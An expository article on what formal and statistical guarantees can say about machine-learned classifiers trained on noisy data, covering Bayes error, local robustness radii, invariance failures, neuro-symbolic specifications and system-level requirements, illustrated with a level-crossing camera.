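# Formal guarantees for machine-learned models trained on noisy data

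## What a guarantee about a learned model says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a specification in every case. A specification is a written requirement precise enough that a given behaviour either meets it or does not. The method developed around programs that people write line by line. A learned model is instead a function, such as a neural network, whose parameters a training procedure has fitted to example data. For most tasks given to such models, nobody can write down the right output for every input. Guarantees for learned models still exist, but they concern narrower properties, or hold only with some probability, or both.

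### A sorting routine and a classifier

Sorting can be fully specified. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) gives a sorting routine a two-clause contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. After the routine has run, the elements must be in ascending order, and the array must hold the same elements as before, each the same number of times. The second clause is needed because a routine that overwrote every array with 1, 2, 3, 4 would satisfy the first. A lemma then shows that two sorted sequences with the same elements are identical, so the array 9, 3, 6, 9 has exactly one correct result. A proof that the routine meets the contract covers every array and uses no example data.

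Such proofs still take a lot of work. In 2013 a group that included de Gouw and de Boer tried to verify TimSort, the default sorting algorithm of Java, Android and Python. They could not, because the algorithm, which was already running on billions of devices, contained an error. TimSort cuts an array into sorted stretches, stores their lengths and merges them. Its designers relied on each stored length being greater than the sum of the next two, but the code checked only the last three lengths, which does not guarantee this for all of them. The group constructed an array that made TimSort crash, then verified a repaired version that checks the last four lengths, in a proof of more than two million inference steps.

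In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) compare tax software with a system that writes captions for images. A tax return is right or wrong, and a single wrong return for valid input is a bug. Human judges rate the captions and may disagree, and developers use machine learning for this task because they have no specification to program from. Even when each answer is clearly right or wrong, nobody expects a learned model to be right on every input, only to fit the problem well enough. An accuracy of 99 per cent may be merely acceptable for one task, while 30 per cent is welcome for a harder one. Kästner and colleagues also note that most ordinary software has only informal or partial specifications, though someone could in principle write a better one if asked, and that a learned model can still have some formal requirements, such as fairness conditions.

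### Data, noise and the sources of error

Suppose a railway wants a camera at a level crossing to report whether a person is on the track. Developers collect photographs, and annotators record the answer for each. The training sample is the set of pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, where $x_i$ is a photograph and $y_i$ is its recorded answer. The operational distribution $D$ is the distribution of photographs the camera takes in use, in which dusk, fog and cyclists appear as often as they do at the crossing. The sample may not resemble $D$. For example, photographs from one summer contain no snow.

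Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, take the idea from software engineering, where it goes by the name of operational profile, and define the error of a network $h$ as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong:

$$G(h)=\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq f(x)]\;O_p(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the correct answer, $O_p(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ occurs, and the indicator equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. In the safety standard IEC 61508, this quantity is the probability of failure on demand. A mistake on a frequent input adds more to the error than a mistake on a rare input, so the same network can have a different error at every crossing.

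Noise can affect the inputs or the labels. All measuring devices have finite precision, and *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) points out that this imprecision carries through to the prediction. Rain on a camera lens adds more input noise. Label noise means errors in the recorded answers, such as when an annotator presses the wrong key or overlooks a person in the shade. Ambiguity differs from label noise, although both make annotators disagree. If a certain grey shape at dusk is a person seven times in ten and a signpost the other three, the photograph does not determine the answer, so no annotator is at fault.

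To allow for ambiguity, learning theory lets the answer $y$ vary for one and the same $x$, and writes $R(h)$ for the probability that $h(x)\neq y$. Let $h_n$ be the model that came out of training on $n$ examples, $h_{\mathcal H}$ the best model of the same architecture, and $R^*$ the lowest error that any model at all could reach. Then

$$R(h_n)=\underbrace{R(h_n)-R(h_{\mathcal H})}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{R(h_{\mathcal H})-R^*}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R^*}_{\text{Bayes error}}$$

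*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) credits the clear form of this decomposition to Bottou and Bousquet. In an invented example, the crossing model errs on 9 per cent of photographs, the best network of its architecture on 5 per cent, and the best possible model on 3 per cent. The estimation error is then 4 percentage points, the approximation error 2 and the Bayes error 3.

More photographs of the same kind reduce the estimation error, and so does better training. The approximation error does not depend on the data, but a richer architecture reduces it. In the classical account, which *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) sets out, a richer architecture also increases the estimation error, because a fixed sample gives less accurate estimates across a larger class of functions. Bensalem and colleagues note the belief that very large models, often with more parameters than the data would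 seem to warrant, can perform well anyway, which would make the trade-off less strict in practice than in theory.

Neither remedy touches the Bayes error. For two classes, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, start from a well-known formula:

$$R^*=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\min\{\eta(x),\,1-\eta(x)\}\big]$$

where $\eta(x)$ is the probability that the answer is "person" given photograph $x$. The best possible guess is the likelier answer, and it fails with the probability of the other one. For the grey shape that is 0.3. If one photograph in ten is like that and the rest are clear, the Bayes error is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 per cent.

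Label noise can produce a nonzero Bayes error even when the classes are unambiguous. In one example from Ushio and colleagues, two classes never overlap, but each label is flipped at random with probability $\nu$. The Bayes error measured against the recorded labels is then $\nu$ (for $\nu$ below one half). With 5 per cent of labels flipped, a flawless model would score 5 per cent error, so a bound on disagreement with the recorded labels does not by itself bound the model's actual mistakes.

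Most methods for estimating $R^*$ in the two-class case work from inputs with one label each. A simpler method collects several labels for each input and substitutes their average for $\eta(x)$ in the formula, without using the inputs themselves. With only one label per input, this estimate is always zero, because there is no disagreement to measure. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 small images, here sorted into animals and everything else, with about 50 labels per image. For this set, Ushio and colleagues prove that averaging the labels biases the estimate by at most 0.00276, compared with 0.557 under an earlier bound.

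The Bayes error, which is the lowest possible error, depends on how people label the data. The makers of CIFAR-10 gathered images by searching for class names, then shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels and had people filter out the mislabelled ones. For the later CIFAR-10H labels, between 47 and 63 people per image judged what the shrunken picture showed. The raw votes give an estimated Bayes error above the 0.05 per cent test error that a network had reached on the original labels. The lowest possible error cannot exceed an achieved error except by chance, so the two figures belong to different labelling processes.

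Text labels raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates the irreducible error at 0.206 to 0.261 for irony and 0.116 to 0.149 for whether a text expresses emotion at all. Irony also has the highest estimated rate of annotation noise, 0.257, which suggests that a substantial part of the disagreement comes from careless or mistaken labelling that better annotation would remove.

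What counts as "irreducible" therefore depends on the choice of inputs and labels. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), show two classes that overlap on one measured feature but separate completely once a second feature is added. A thermal camera might provide such a feature for the grey shape. The extra feature also makes the model harder to fit, so it needs more data. *JUCAL* (2026) adds that more features lower the ambiguity on average but can raise it for particular subgroups.

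The literature calls the irreducible part of uncertainty aleatoric and the reducible part epistemic, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes equating epistemic with reducible. In its counterexample, the training data carry no information about an unknown quantity, however large the sample, though a single observation from elsewhere would reveal it. Similarly, ten thousand more summer photographs would not reduce the uncertainty about how the crossing model behaves in snow, but a few winter photographs might.

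### Three forms of guarantee

Let $\varphi(x,h(x))$ stand for "the output of the model on $x$ meets the requirement". A deterministic guarantee has the form

$$\forall x\in X:\ \varphi(x,h(x))$$

The guarantee is that the property holds for every input $x$ in the set $X$. The set may be large, or it may contain only the images within a fixed distance of one photograph. Requiring the model to give the same answer for all of those images is called local robustness.

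A probabilistic guarantee replaces the set with a distribution:

$$P_{x\sim D}\big(\text{not }\varphi(x,h(x))\big)\le\varepsilon$$

In words: when an input comes up according to $D$, the probability of failure is at most $\varepsilon$. To prove this outright one must know enough about $D$. An engineer who adds random noise to an image knows the distribution of that noise exactly, but nobody knows the distribution of photographs at a level crossing, and people have to infer what they can from samples. The result is a statistical guarantee:

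$$P_{S\sim D^n}\Big(P_{x\sim D}\big(\text{not }\varphi(x,h(x))\big)\le\varepsilon\Big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The guarantee is that, with confidence $1-\delta$ over the draw of a sample $S$ of $n$ cases, the probability of failure is at most $\varepsilon$. The probability of failure is taken over future inputs, and the confidence is taken over samples that the engineers might have drawn. The model or the bound $\varepsilon$ depends on the sample. If a hundred teams each drew their own sample and applied the same valid method with $\delta=0.05$, we would expect at most about five to announce a false bound, and no team could tell from the formula whether its own bound was false.

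Bensalem and colleagues rank deterministic guarantees as the strongest, followed by probabilistic and then statistical ones. They consider deterministic guarantees infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain, and they say practical methods for tight probabilistic guarantees are lacking. The ranking holds when all three cover the same inputs. A proof over a set $X$ bounds the failure probability in use only by the probability that an input falls outside $X$. If $X$ contains 99.9 per cent of the camera's future inputs, the bound is $\varepsilon=0.001$. A proof about the neighbourhood of one photograph gives almost no useful bound for a day's traffic, because nearly all the inputs fall outside that neighbourhood.

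An $\varepsilon$ also needs a unit. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites thresholds of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for aircraft and $10^{-4}$ per item for robots that handle goods. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 864,000 a day, so a system with a failure probability of one in a million per picture would fail nearly once a day on average.

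The guarantee is also an average. *CUBICS* (2026) separates conditional guarantees, one for each situation, from a marginal guarantee that combines them according to how often each situation occurs. Suppose the crossing model fails on 0.1 per cent of daylight pictures and 4 per cent of night pictures. The same model then has a marginal failure rate of about 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of pictures are taken at night, and about 2 per cent if half are.

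### The binary and the probabilistic view

Bensalem and colleagues observe two views of safety in the wider community. The binary view is that safety requires a definite boundary between what a system can and cannot do, and that anyone who fully understands this boundary can confidently operate the system within it. The probabilistic view is that modern systems and their surroundings are too uncertain for anyone to locate the boundary precisely, and that the boundary itself may be blurred. On this view, safety assurance should consider how likely different outcomes are and manage the remaining risk.

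One argument for the binary view is that a proof over a set holds regardless of how often each input in the set occurs. Engineers therefore don't need to know the operational distribution, and rare inputs, such as the array that crashed TimSort, are covered as fully as common ones. A definite boundary also lets operators follow a clear rule, such as closing the gates whenever visibility drops below the range the proof covers. He et al. argue for probabilistic safety but grant that deterministic proof is the theoretical ideal, since it would spare engineers the endless search for corner cases.

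Their objection is about feasibility. The number of scenarios to consider grows exponentially with the number of variables in the environment, and proof methods for large models tend either to take prohibitively long or to be very conservative, failing to certify systems that are safe. He and colleagues know of no autonomous vehicle that anyone has shown to be crash-free in real traffic. Bensalem and colleagues, who also favour the probabilistic view, add that failures of neural networks are too easy to find for perfection to be likely. They propose pairing a network with a runtime monitor that can reject its decisions.

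A defender of the binary view can reply that $\varepsilon$ is only as reliable as the distribution it is based on. He et al. themselves warn that tests in simulation may underestimate the risk, because the simulated environment differs from the real one. A tolerated failure rate also does not show which cases will fail. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can describe the relevant inputs in advance. Bensalem et al. accept that the binary view may hold for traditional systems with simple, predictable behaviour.

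### The order of the work

Engineers who hold either view have the same tasks, in the same order. They first write the requirement, specifying which inputs it covers, what counts as a failure and, for a probability, the unit. They then check the requirement against the data. If the Bayes error is 3 per cent, no model can meet a requirement of at most 2 per cent error, and a different sensor or better labels would help more than a larger network. It makes sense to prove the property, or to estimate a failure probability where a proof isn't feasible, only after this check.

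The last task is to keep the guarantee valid in use. Retraining produces a new function that the old proof may not cover, and a new camera or season changes the operational distribution. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) draws on AMLAS, a framework for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. Because of such changes, AMLAS spreads safety work over the whole development lifecycle of a learned component. It also supplies patterns for the safety case, the structured argument that links each claim to its evidence.

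## Writing the requirement as a formula

Engineers write a requirement as a formula and give it to a verifier, a program that tries to prove properties of a network. The formula can refer to the network's input and output numbers and to anything defined in terms of them. For the level-crossing camera, the input is a list of pixel brightnesses. Engineers can easily write that the output must lie between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write that the camera must report a person exactly when one is on the track.

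### Properties of the function and properties of the world

Some requirements concern the function alone. Suppose the railway also trains a network to estimate a train's stopping distance from its speed, its weight and the slope of the line. An output range is the requirement

$$\forall x\in X:\ l\le h(x)\le u$$

and monotonicity in speed is the requirement

$$\forall x,x'\in X:\ \big(x_{\text{speed}}\le x'_{\text{speed}}\ \text{and}\ x_k=x'_k\ \text{for every other}\ k\big)\Rightarrow h(x)\le h(x')$$

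In words, a faster train must never get a shorter estimate than a slower train that is otherwise the same. In principle, the network's weights alone determine whether either formula is true.

Other requirements tie the output to the world. For the camera, the natural one is

$$\forall x\in X:\ h(x)=\text{person}\iff f(x)=\text{person}$$

where $f(x)$ is the correct answer. This looks like a formula, but $f$ is only a name, because no one has defined it over pixels. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, remark that writing a proper specification over the input space by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the task directly. For ambiguous photographs, such as the grey shape at dusk, there is not even an exact $f$ to look for.

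In practice, labelled examples stand in for $f$, and a model can fit the examples while computing something else. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes how, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers used a common set of children's chest scans as the control group for scans of Covid patients. The resulting models distinguished adults from children instead of detecting Covid. The paper argues that specifying and verifying requirements would greatly reduce the risk of such behaviour. A requirement that the prediction must not depend on the patient's age would have exposed this error, but someone would first have had to think of it and define how age shows in a scan.

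### Rules from domain knowledge

Where the inputs are measured quantities with names, experts can write rules of the form

$$\forall x\in X:\ a(x)\Rightarrow b(h(x))$$

in which $a$ describes a situation and $b$ the acceptable outputs. The best-known examples come from aircraft collision avoidance, where the inputs are distances, speeds and angles. For the stopping-distance network, a rule might state that a train travelling above 100 kilometres an hour must never get an estimate below 300 metres.

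Such rules are only as complete as the experts' list of situations, and they often leave much of the network's behaviour unspecified. A network that returned ten kilometres for every train would be useless, yet it would satisfy this rule, the monotonicity requirement and any output range that includes ten kilometres. Rules of this kind are also hard to write for photographs, because a single pixel has no meaning an expert could refer to.

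### Local robustness, and a radius that is too small

For images, engineers usually require instead that the answer should stay the same when the picture barely changes. Let $F_k(x)$ be the score that the network gives to class $k$, so that the prediction is the class with the highest score. Local robustness at an image $x$ with label $i$ is the requirement

$$\forall x':\ \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ F_i(x')>F_j(x')\ \text{ for every } j\ne i$$

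The quantity $\|x'-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single pixel, and the images that satisfy the condition form a "ball" of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, $\varepsilon=0.05$ lets all pixels change at once, each by up to a twentieth of the scale. Other common distances are the $L_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $L_0$ norm, which counts the pixels that change.

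By itself, this is a property of the function and does not ensure that its answers are correct. For example, a network that answers "no person" to every photograph gives a constant answer in every ball. Engineers connect the requirement to the world by setting $i$ to the recorded label of $x$, which assumes that the annotator was right and that the same label is correct for every point in the ball.

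Geng and colleagues call this approach "data as specification" and tested its coverage on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. For one test image of a 1, the closest training image was 0.53 away in the $L_\infty$ norm. They also found an adversarial example, an image altered to mislead the network, 0.2 away from that training image. The network classified it as an 8. Any ball that a verifier can prove correct around the training image must therefore have a radius below 0.2, which is far too small to include the test image. The largest radius in the 2021 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, was 0.05, and any two images of the same digit were much further apart than that. Geng and colleagues report that the neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0 per cent of the test images.

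An engineer could run the verifier again on each new photograph, with the ball centred on that photograph. Because no annotator has labelled it, $i$ has to be the network's own prediction. A proof then establishes that the prediction is stable, though the prediction can still be wrong. If the proof fails, the failure is a useful warning sign.

Enlarging the balls until they reach the test images does not work either. The test image in the example needed a radius of 0.53, but at any radius of 0.5 or more, every ball contains the same uniformly grey image, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey. No network could then meet the requirement, since it would have to give ten different answers for that one image.

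### A radius that is too large

The requirement goes wrong well before that point, because the true class can change inside the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two failures. In a sensitivity failure, a small change leaves the true class as it was but alters the prediction. In an invariance failure, a small change alters the true class but the prediction stays the same:

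$$\|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad h(x^*)=h(x),\qquad f(x^*)\ne f(x)$$

Images that people cannot assign to any class do not count. The size of the smallest change that produces a different class is

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\|:\ f(x+\Delta)\ \text{is a class other than}\ f(x)\}$$

If $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\varepsilon^*(x)$, any network that meets the robustness requirement at $x$ must be wrong somewhere in the ball. With a smaller $\varepsilon$, the requirement does not cover harmless changes larger than $\varepsilon$.

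Both can happen at once in the level-crossing example. Take a grey photograph of 1000 × 600 pixels in which a distant person covers 1,000 pixels, each 0.3 darker than the background. Painting the person out is a change of $0.3\sqrt{1000}\approx 9.5$ in the $L_2$ norm, while brightening the whole photograph by a barely visible 0.02 is a change of $0.02\sqrt{600{,}000}\approx 15.5$. Any radius large enough to cover the brightening therefore also requires the network to keep reporting the person after they have been painted out. The $L_\infty$ norm correctly treats painting the person out as the larger change, at 0.3 compared with 0.02, but it fails in fog. If the person is only 0.05 darker than the fog behind them, painting them out is a change of 0.05, while a passing cloud that darkens the scene by 0.2 is a change four times as large.

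To repair this, a better measure of distance would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given the distance, a classifier can store one correctly labelled image per class and assign each new image to the class of the nearest stored image. It never errs, because the stored image from the right class is always nearest. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields such a distance if we set the distance to 0 within a class and 1 between classes.

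Tramèr and colleagues ran a study with people to find out how often the true class changes within radii that researchers were using. For each of 100 MNIST test images, an algorithm looked for a nearby image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the test image towards it within the permitted distance. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a digit other than the original.

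| Permitted change | How the image was altered | Share of images whose digit changed for people |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| $L_\infty$, $\varepsilon=0.3$ | algorithm | 21% |
| $L_\infty$, $\varepsilon=0.3$ | by hand | 26% |
| $L_\infty$, $\varepsilon=0.4$ | algorithm | 37% |
| $L_\infty$, $\varepsilon=0.4$ | by hand | 88% |
| $L_0$ (median of 25 pixels in successful cases) | algorithm | 55% |

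All evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 untouched digits, and over 90 per cent agreed on the other two.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that other researchers had proved to be 87 per cent accurate under every change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the algorithm had altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, roughly as the proof suggested. Its label matched what people saw in the altered images 63 per cent of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60). On the 50 images altered by hand, its label matched what people saw 12 per cent of the time, which is about the rate of random guessing among ten digits. The proof was mathematically correct, but the formula required the original label even where the alteration had made that label wrong.

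Networks built for robustness also did worse on such images than an undefended one. Among the algorithm's successful alterations at a radius of 0.3, the undefended network's labels matched people's on 33 per cent, and those of a network trained to resist changes of that size matched on none. Agreement fell as the training radius grew, and even networks trained for radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

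Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task to explain why such networks score well on ordinary test images. The true class depends only on one number, which is +½ or −½, so a change of ½ is enough to remove the distinction. A second number, which is +1 or −1, nearly always agrees with the class in the cleaned-up data that developers collect, but hardly does outside those data. If the two agree 99 per cent of the time, a model that uses only the second number scores about 99 per cent, and it keeps that score under changes of up to 0.99. The model is therefore robust to changes well beyond the size that can alter the true class, and testing it on the same kind of cleaned-up data cannot expose the mistake. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may play the role of the second number for the digit 8. Adding rotated and shifted copies to the training data improved the networks' agreement with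 people, but the networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

The study used MNIST, a simple collection, because in 2020 it was the only vision task on which networks had become robust within sizeable balls. There is less evidence for natural photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite an example in which a change of 16/255, about 0.06, makes a picture of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and shower curtains are also a class in that collection. They also argue that any collection with small objects will have the problem under the $L_2$ norm, as the example of the distant person illustrates. A certificate at a radius of 0.05 on MNIST is still a true statement about a region that, on Geng and colleagues' measurements, contains none of the test images.

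### Changes that have a meaning

Instead of letting every pixel vary independently, engineers can list changes that ought not to matter. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, would rather see robustness to "semantic" changes suited to the task, such as rotating or darkening an image, than robustness to changes in arbitrary pixels. If $R_\theta x$ is the image $x$ turned by an angle $\theta$, the requirement for rotation is

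$$\forall\theta\in[-10^\circ,10^\circ]:\ h(R_\theta x)=h(x)$$

Such a requirement allows some changes that alter many pixels and excludes some that alter few. A slight rotation moves every edge in a photograph but leaves the person in it. Painting the person out can be a smaller change in pixels, but no rotation about the centre of the picture does that. Choosing a limit is less of a problem than it was with a radius, but someone still has to set the range of rotations, since a 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9. The list of changes also covers only what its writer anticipated. A camera that passes for rotation and brightness may still fail when a spider builds a web across the lens.

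The task determines which changes to an input should not affect a model's output. Wing gives the example of a network that recognises cars. On the road, it should recognise a dented car as well as an undented one, but on a factory line that checks new cars for damage, it has to detect the dent. The same change to the same photographs calls for opposite requirements, so no general theory of images can supply the formula.

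### Definitions taken from a network

Since nobody can define "person" over pixels, one proposal is to let another network stand in for the concept. Xie, Kersting and Neider set this out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), with the example that an autonomous vehicle has to stop in front of a stop sign. For the level crossing, let $g$ be a separately trained detector of people. The requirement becomes

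$$\forall x\in X:\ g(x)=\text{person}\Rightarrow h(x)=\text{person}$$

Both $g$ and $h$ are networks with known weights, so a verifier can treat them as one larger network and look for an input that breaks the rule.

If the proof succeeds over all the camera's inputs, $h$ can miss a person only where $g$ also misses one, so the miss rate of $h$ is at most that of $g$. Suppose $g$ is a large, slow detector that misses 1 per cent of people, and $h$ is a small one that runs inside the camera. The proof then limits $h$ to a miss rate of at most 1 per cent, but that figure is an estimate from testing $g$ on photographs, so the combined guarantee is statistical. Two networks trained on the same summer photographs may also both miss people in snow, and a proof that they agree would not reveal this. A verifier also searches all of $X$, which may include meaningless patterns of pixels that $g$ classifies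 as a person. If $h$ disagrees with $g$ on one of these, the proof fails, even though the disagreement does not matter at the crossing.

Geng and colleagues take the definition from inside the network that they are checking. In the networks they study, each neuron passes on its input if that is positive and passes on zero otherwise, so for any image each neuron is either active or inactive. An activation pattern $P=(A,D)$ names a set $A$ of neurons that must be active and a set $D$ that must be inactive, and leaves the others free. To find the pattern for the digit 1, they run all training images of a 1 through the network. A neuron goes into $A$ if it is active for at least a fraction $\delta$ of them, and into $D$ if it is active for at most $1-\delta$. The requirement is then

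$$\forall x:\ x\ \text{follows}\ P_i\ \Rightarrow\ F_i(x)>F_j(x)\ \text{ for every } j\ne i$$

It contains no radius, and two images that are far apart in pixels can follow the same pattern.

Geng and colleagues proved this for the digit 1 over the entire input space, with $\delta=0.99$. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84 per cent. The fraction is lower for other digits, for example 696 of 974 for the digit 8. With $\delta=1.0$, the pattern for the digit 1 covers 1,124 of its test images, but it is so loose that the verifier found misclassified inputs that follow it. With $\delta=0.90$, it covers only 126. Under the value 0.99, they could also prove that no input follows the patterns of two different digits, whereas at 1.0 every pair of digits had inputs that follow both patterns.

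A requirement can combine a pattern with a ball, so that it applies only to images that are near $x$ and also follow the pattern. On CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues took seven cases from the competition for which an adversarial example was already known. With $\delta=0.9$ and a radius of 0.12, ten times the competition's, they obtained proofs for three of the seven, and each proof ruled out only one wrong class.

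Geng and colleagues suggest that their pattern is, to some extent, a reasonable machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in MNIST. A more cautious description is that it defines what this network classifies as a 1. They acknowledge that meaningless images can follow a pattern as well as good ones. If the network had learned to rely on the wrong feature, as the Covid models did, the pattern would reflect that reliance and the proof would still hold. The evidence linking the pattern to real digits comes from counting test images, as it does for any accuracy score. Retraining the network also changes its neurons, so the pattern has to be found and proved again.

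### Rates, and the place of the data

All the formulas so far speak of every input in some set. Many requirements are really about rates, such as how many of the people on the track the camera detects. Kawamoto, in *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2019), shows that a formal logic can express these too. A possible world in this logic is a possible dataset, and formulas can compare the model's answer with the label that a person would assign. In ordinary notation, a requirement on recall, the share of actual people that the camera reports, is

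$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(h(x)=\text{person}\mid y=\text{person}\big)\ge 0.99$$

Robustness then means that such a formula remains true in every world whose data differ only slightly from the present one.

To write an exact formula, an engineer has to choose which rates to constrain. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) describes a cancer-screening model that finds most cancers, but only one in a hundred of its alarms is right. A program that always answers "no cancer" is more accurate overall and finds none. A requirement on accuracy alone would favour this useless program, so the engineer has to state recall and precision (the share of alarms that are right) separately. Writing the requirement as a formula does not establish that it is true, which still depends on the unknown $D$ and on the recorded labels.

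Wing argues that this dependence on data belongs in the statement to be verified. Classical verification proves $M\models P$, which reads "the program $M$ satisfies the property $P$". When a program interacts with other things, such as an operating system, engineers add a description $E$ of that environment and prove $E,M\models P$. For a learned model, Wing proposes

$$D,M\models P$$

where $D$ describes the data, including data that the model has not yet met. The next decision is what the formula should quantify over. Wing rules out "for all distributions", because a model is built to work only on distributions that arise in the real world. What remains is a class $\mathcal D$ of plausible ones:

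$$\forall D\in\mathcal D:\ P_{x\sim D}(\text{failure})\le\varepsilon$$

The crossing model has a failure rate of 0.1 per cent by day and 4 per cent by night, so if a share $q$ of the pictures is taken at night, its overall failure rate is $0.001+0.039q$. This rate is within a limit of 1 per cent for every distribution with $q$ up to about 0.23, and exceeds it beyond that. "At most 1 per cent failures" is therefore neither true nor false of this model until someone specifies the class of distributions, here by stating which values of $q$ count. The statement also assumes that the day and night rates stay the same.

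Wing notes that describing unseen data requires assumptions, which may well be the same ones used to build the model. If they are wrong, both the proof and the model fail. She suggests checking the description of $D$ by other means, such as the tools statisticians use to criticise their own models, or starting with a description simple enough to check by inspection and refining it in rounds. She also points out that classical verification has the same weakness, since engineers have always had to trust that $E$ and $P$ were right. However, a description of an operating system is usually easier to check than a description of the weather and pedestrians at a crossing.

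### Fit or correctness

Kästner doubts that correctness is the right notion for a learned model. A developer documenting a function that transcribes speech can state little more than that it returns the text spoken in an audio file. In his view, developers therefore evaluate fit, as they do with image captions, either on average over test data or within a particular product. They generalise from observations instead of deducing results from rules, and they have to design the rest of the product to tolerate some wrong answers.

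This makes formulas less decisive, but still useful. One aim of Carnegie Mellon University's *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, the slides of the accompanying course, is to teach students to use invariants to check partial properties of a model with automated tests. Such checks are attractive because the tester does not need to know the right answer. A tester who has no label for a photograph can still see that the prediction changed when the photograph got slightly darker. On this view, a violation is one more piece of evidence about fit, and a model with some violations may still be the best one available.

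*Machine Learning with Requirements* argues the opposite for safety-critical uses, where a single unforeseen mistake can have dramatic consequences. A model with good average fit can still make that mistake, while proving a requirement rules out at least the mistakes it describes. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An engineer can reasonably insist that the stopping-distance network be monotonic without exception, because any violation is an error however good the average fit is. There is no comparable formula for "person", and Kästner's account describes what developers can measure in that case.

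### Requirements for the whole system

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, had already proposed a way round the missing formula. They accept that a specification for a component that recognises objects may be impossible to write, and suggest that it may also be unnecessary. Engineers should specify the system that contains the component. For an autonomous car, with speed $v(t)$ and distance $d(t)$ to the nearest object, their example amounts to

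$$\forall t:\ v(t)>0\Rightarrow d(t)\ge d_{\min}$$

A formula can require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This formula refers to metres and seconds but not to pixels or learning. A car that never moves also satisfies it, so a second requirement must ensure that the car makes progress.

Working back from the system also shows which of the component's errors matter. At the level crossing, the system requirement is that no train enters while a person is on the track. Suppose the camera must start watching 30 seconds before a train arrives, and the train needs 20 seconds to stop. The camera then has 10 seconds, or 100 pictures, to raise the alarm. If the controller brakes the train after any five reports of a person, the camera can miss the person in 95 of the 100 pictures and the train still stops. A miss rate of 4 per cent per picture is therefore harmless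 if the misses are scattered, but not if they all fall on one person in a dark coat, who is then missed in all 100 pictures. The requirement should bound the probability of missing someone for the whole ten seconds, which cannot be determined from the miss rate per picture alone.

Seshia and colleagues think an inexact "likely specification", which software would infer from observed behaviour, could suffice for testing the component itself. The activation patterns of Geng and colleagues are one example of a specification inferred this way.

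The difficulty remains, because a proof about the system needs a model of its environment. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. If engineers respond by allowing other road users to do anything, the verifier reports so many unrealistic accidents that its results are useless. They propose looking for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient to guarantee the requirement and that the system can check while it operates. For the crossing, the assumption might be that visibility exceeds 200 metres, which a separate sensor can measure. In 2017 they wrote that extracting such assumptions was feasible in simple cases.

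## Checking the requirement against noise in the data

Noise in the records makes some requirements impossible to meet, and an engineer can find many of these by arithmetic before running a verifier. Suppose annotators recorded the wrong answer for 2 per cent of the level-crossing photographs, at random, and the draft requirement asks the model to match the record on all of 1,000 photographs. A model that is right about every photograph matches each record with probability 0.98, so it matches all 1,000 with probability

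$$0.98^{1000}\approx 1.7\times10^{-9}$$

That is about 2 in a billion, so the requirement would almost certainly reject a perfect model. A rate of 2 per cent is not pessimistic, since *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3 per cent of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled.

### Agreeing with the records and being right

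Suppose exactly 20 of the 1,000 records are wrong. A model that matches all the records is then wrong about 20 photographs, and a model that is right about all the photographs disagrees with 20 records. A worse model might match the 20 wrong records and disagree with 20 of the correct ones. It is wrong about 40 photographs, yet it agrees with 98 per cent of the records, exactly as the perfect model does. In general, if $w$ records are wrong and the model disagrees with $k$ records, the number $M$ of its actual mistakes satisfies

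$$|k-w|\le M\le k+w$$

With 20 wrong records and 50 disagreements, the model makes between 30 and 70 mistakes, and the score alone does not narrow this down.

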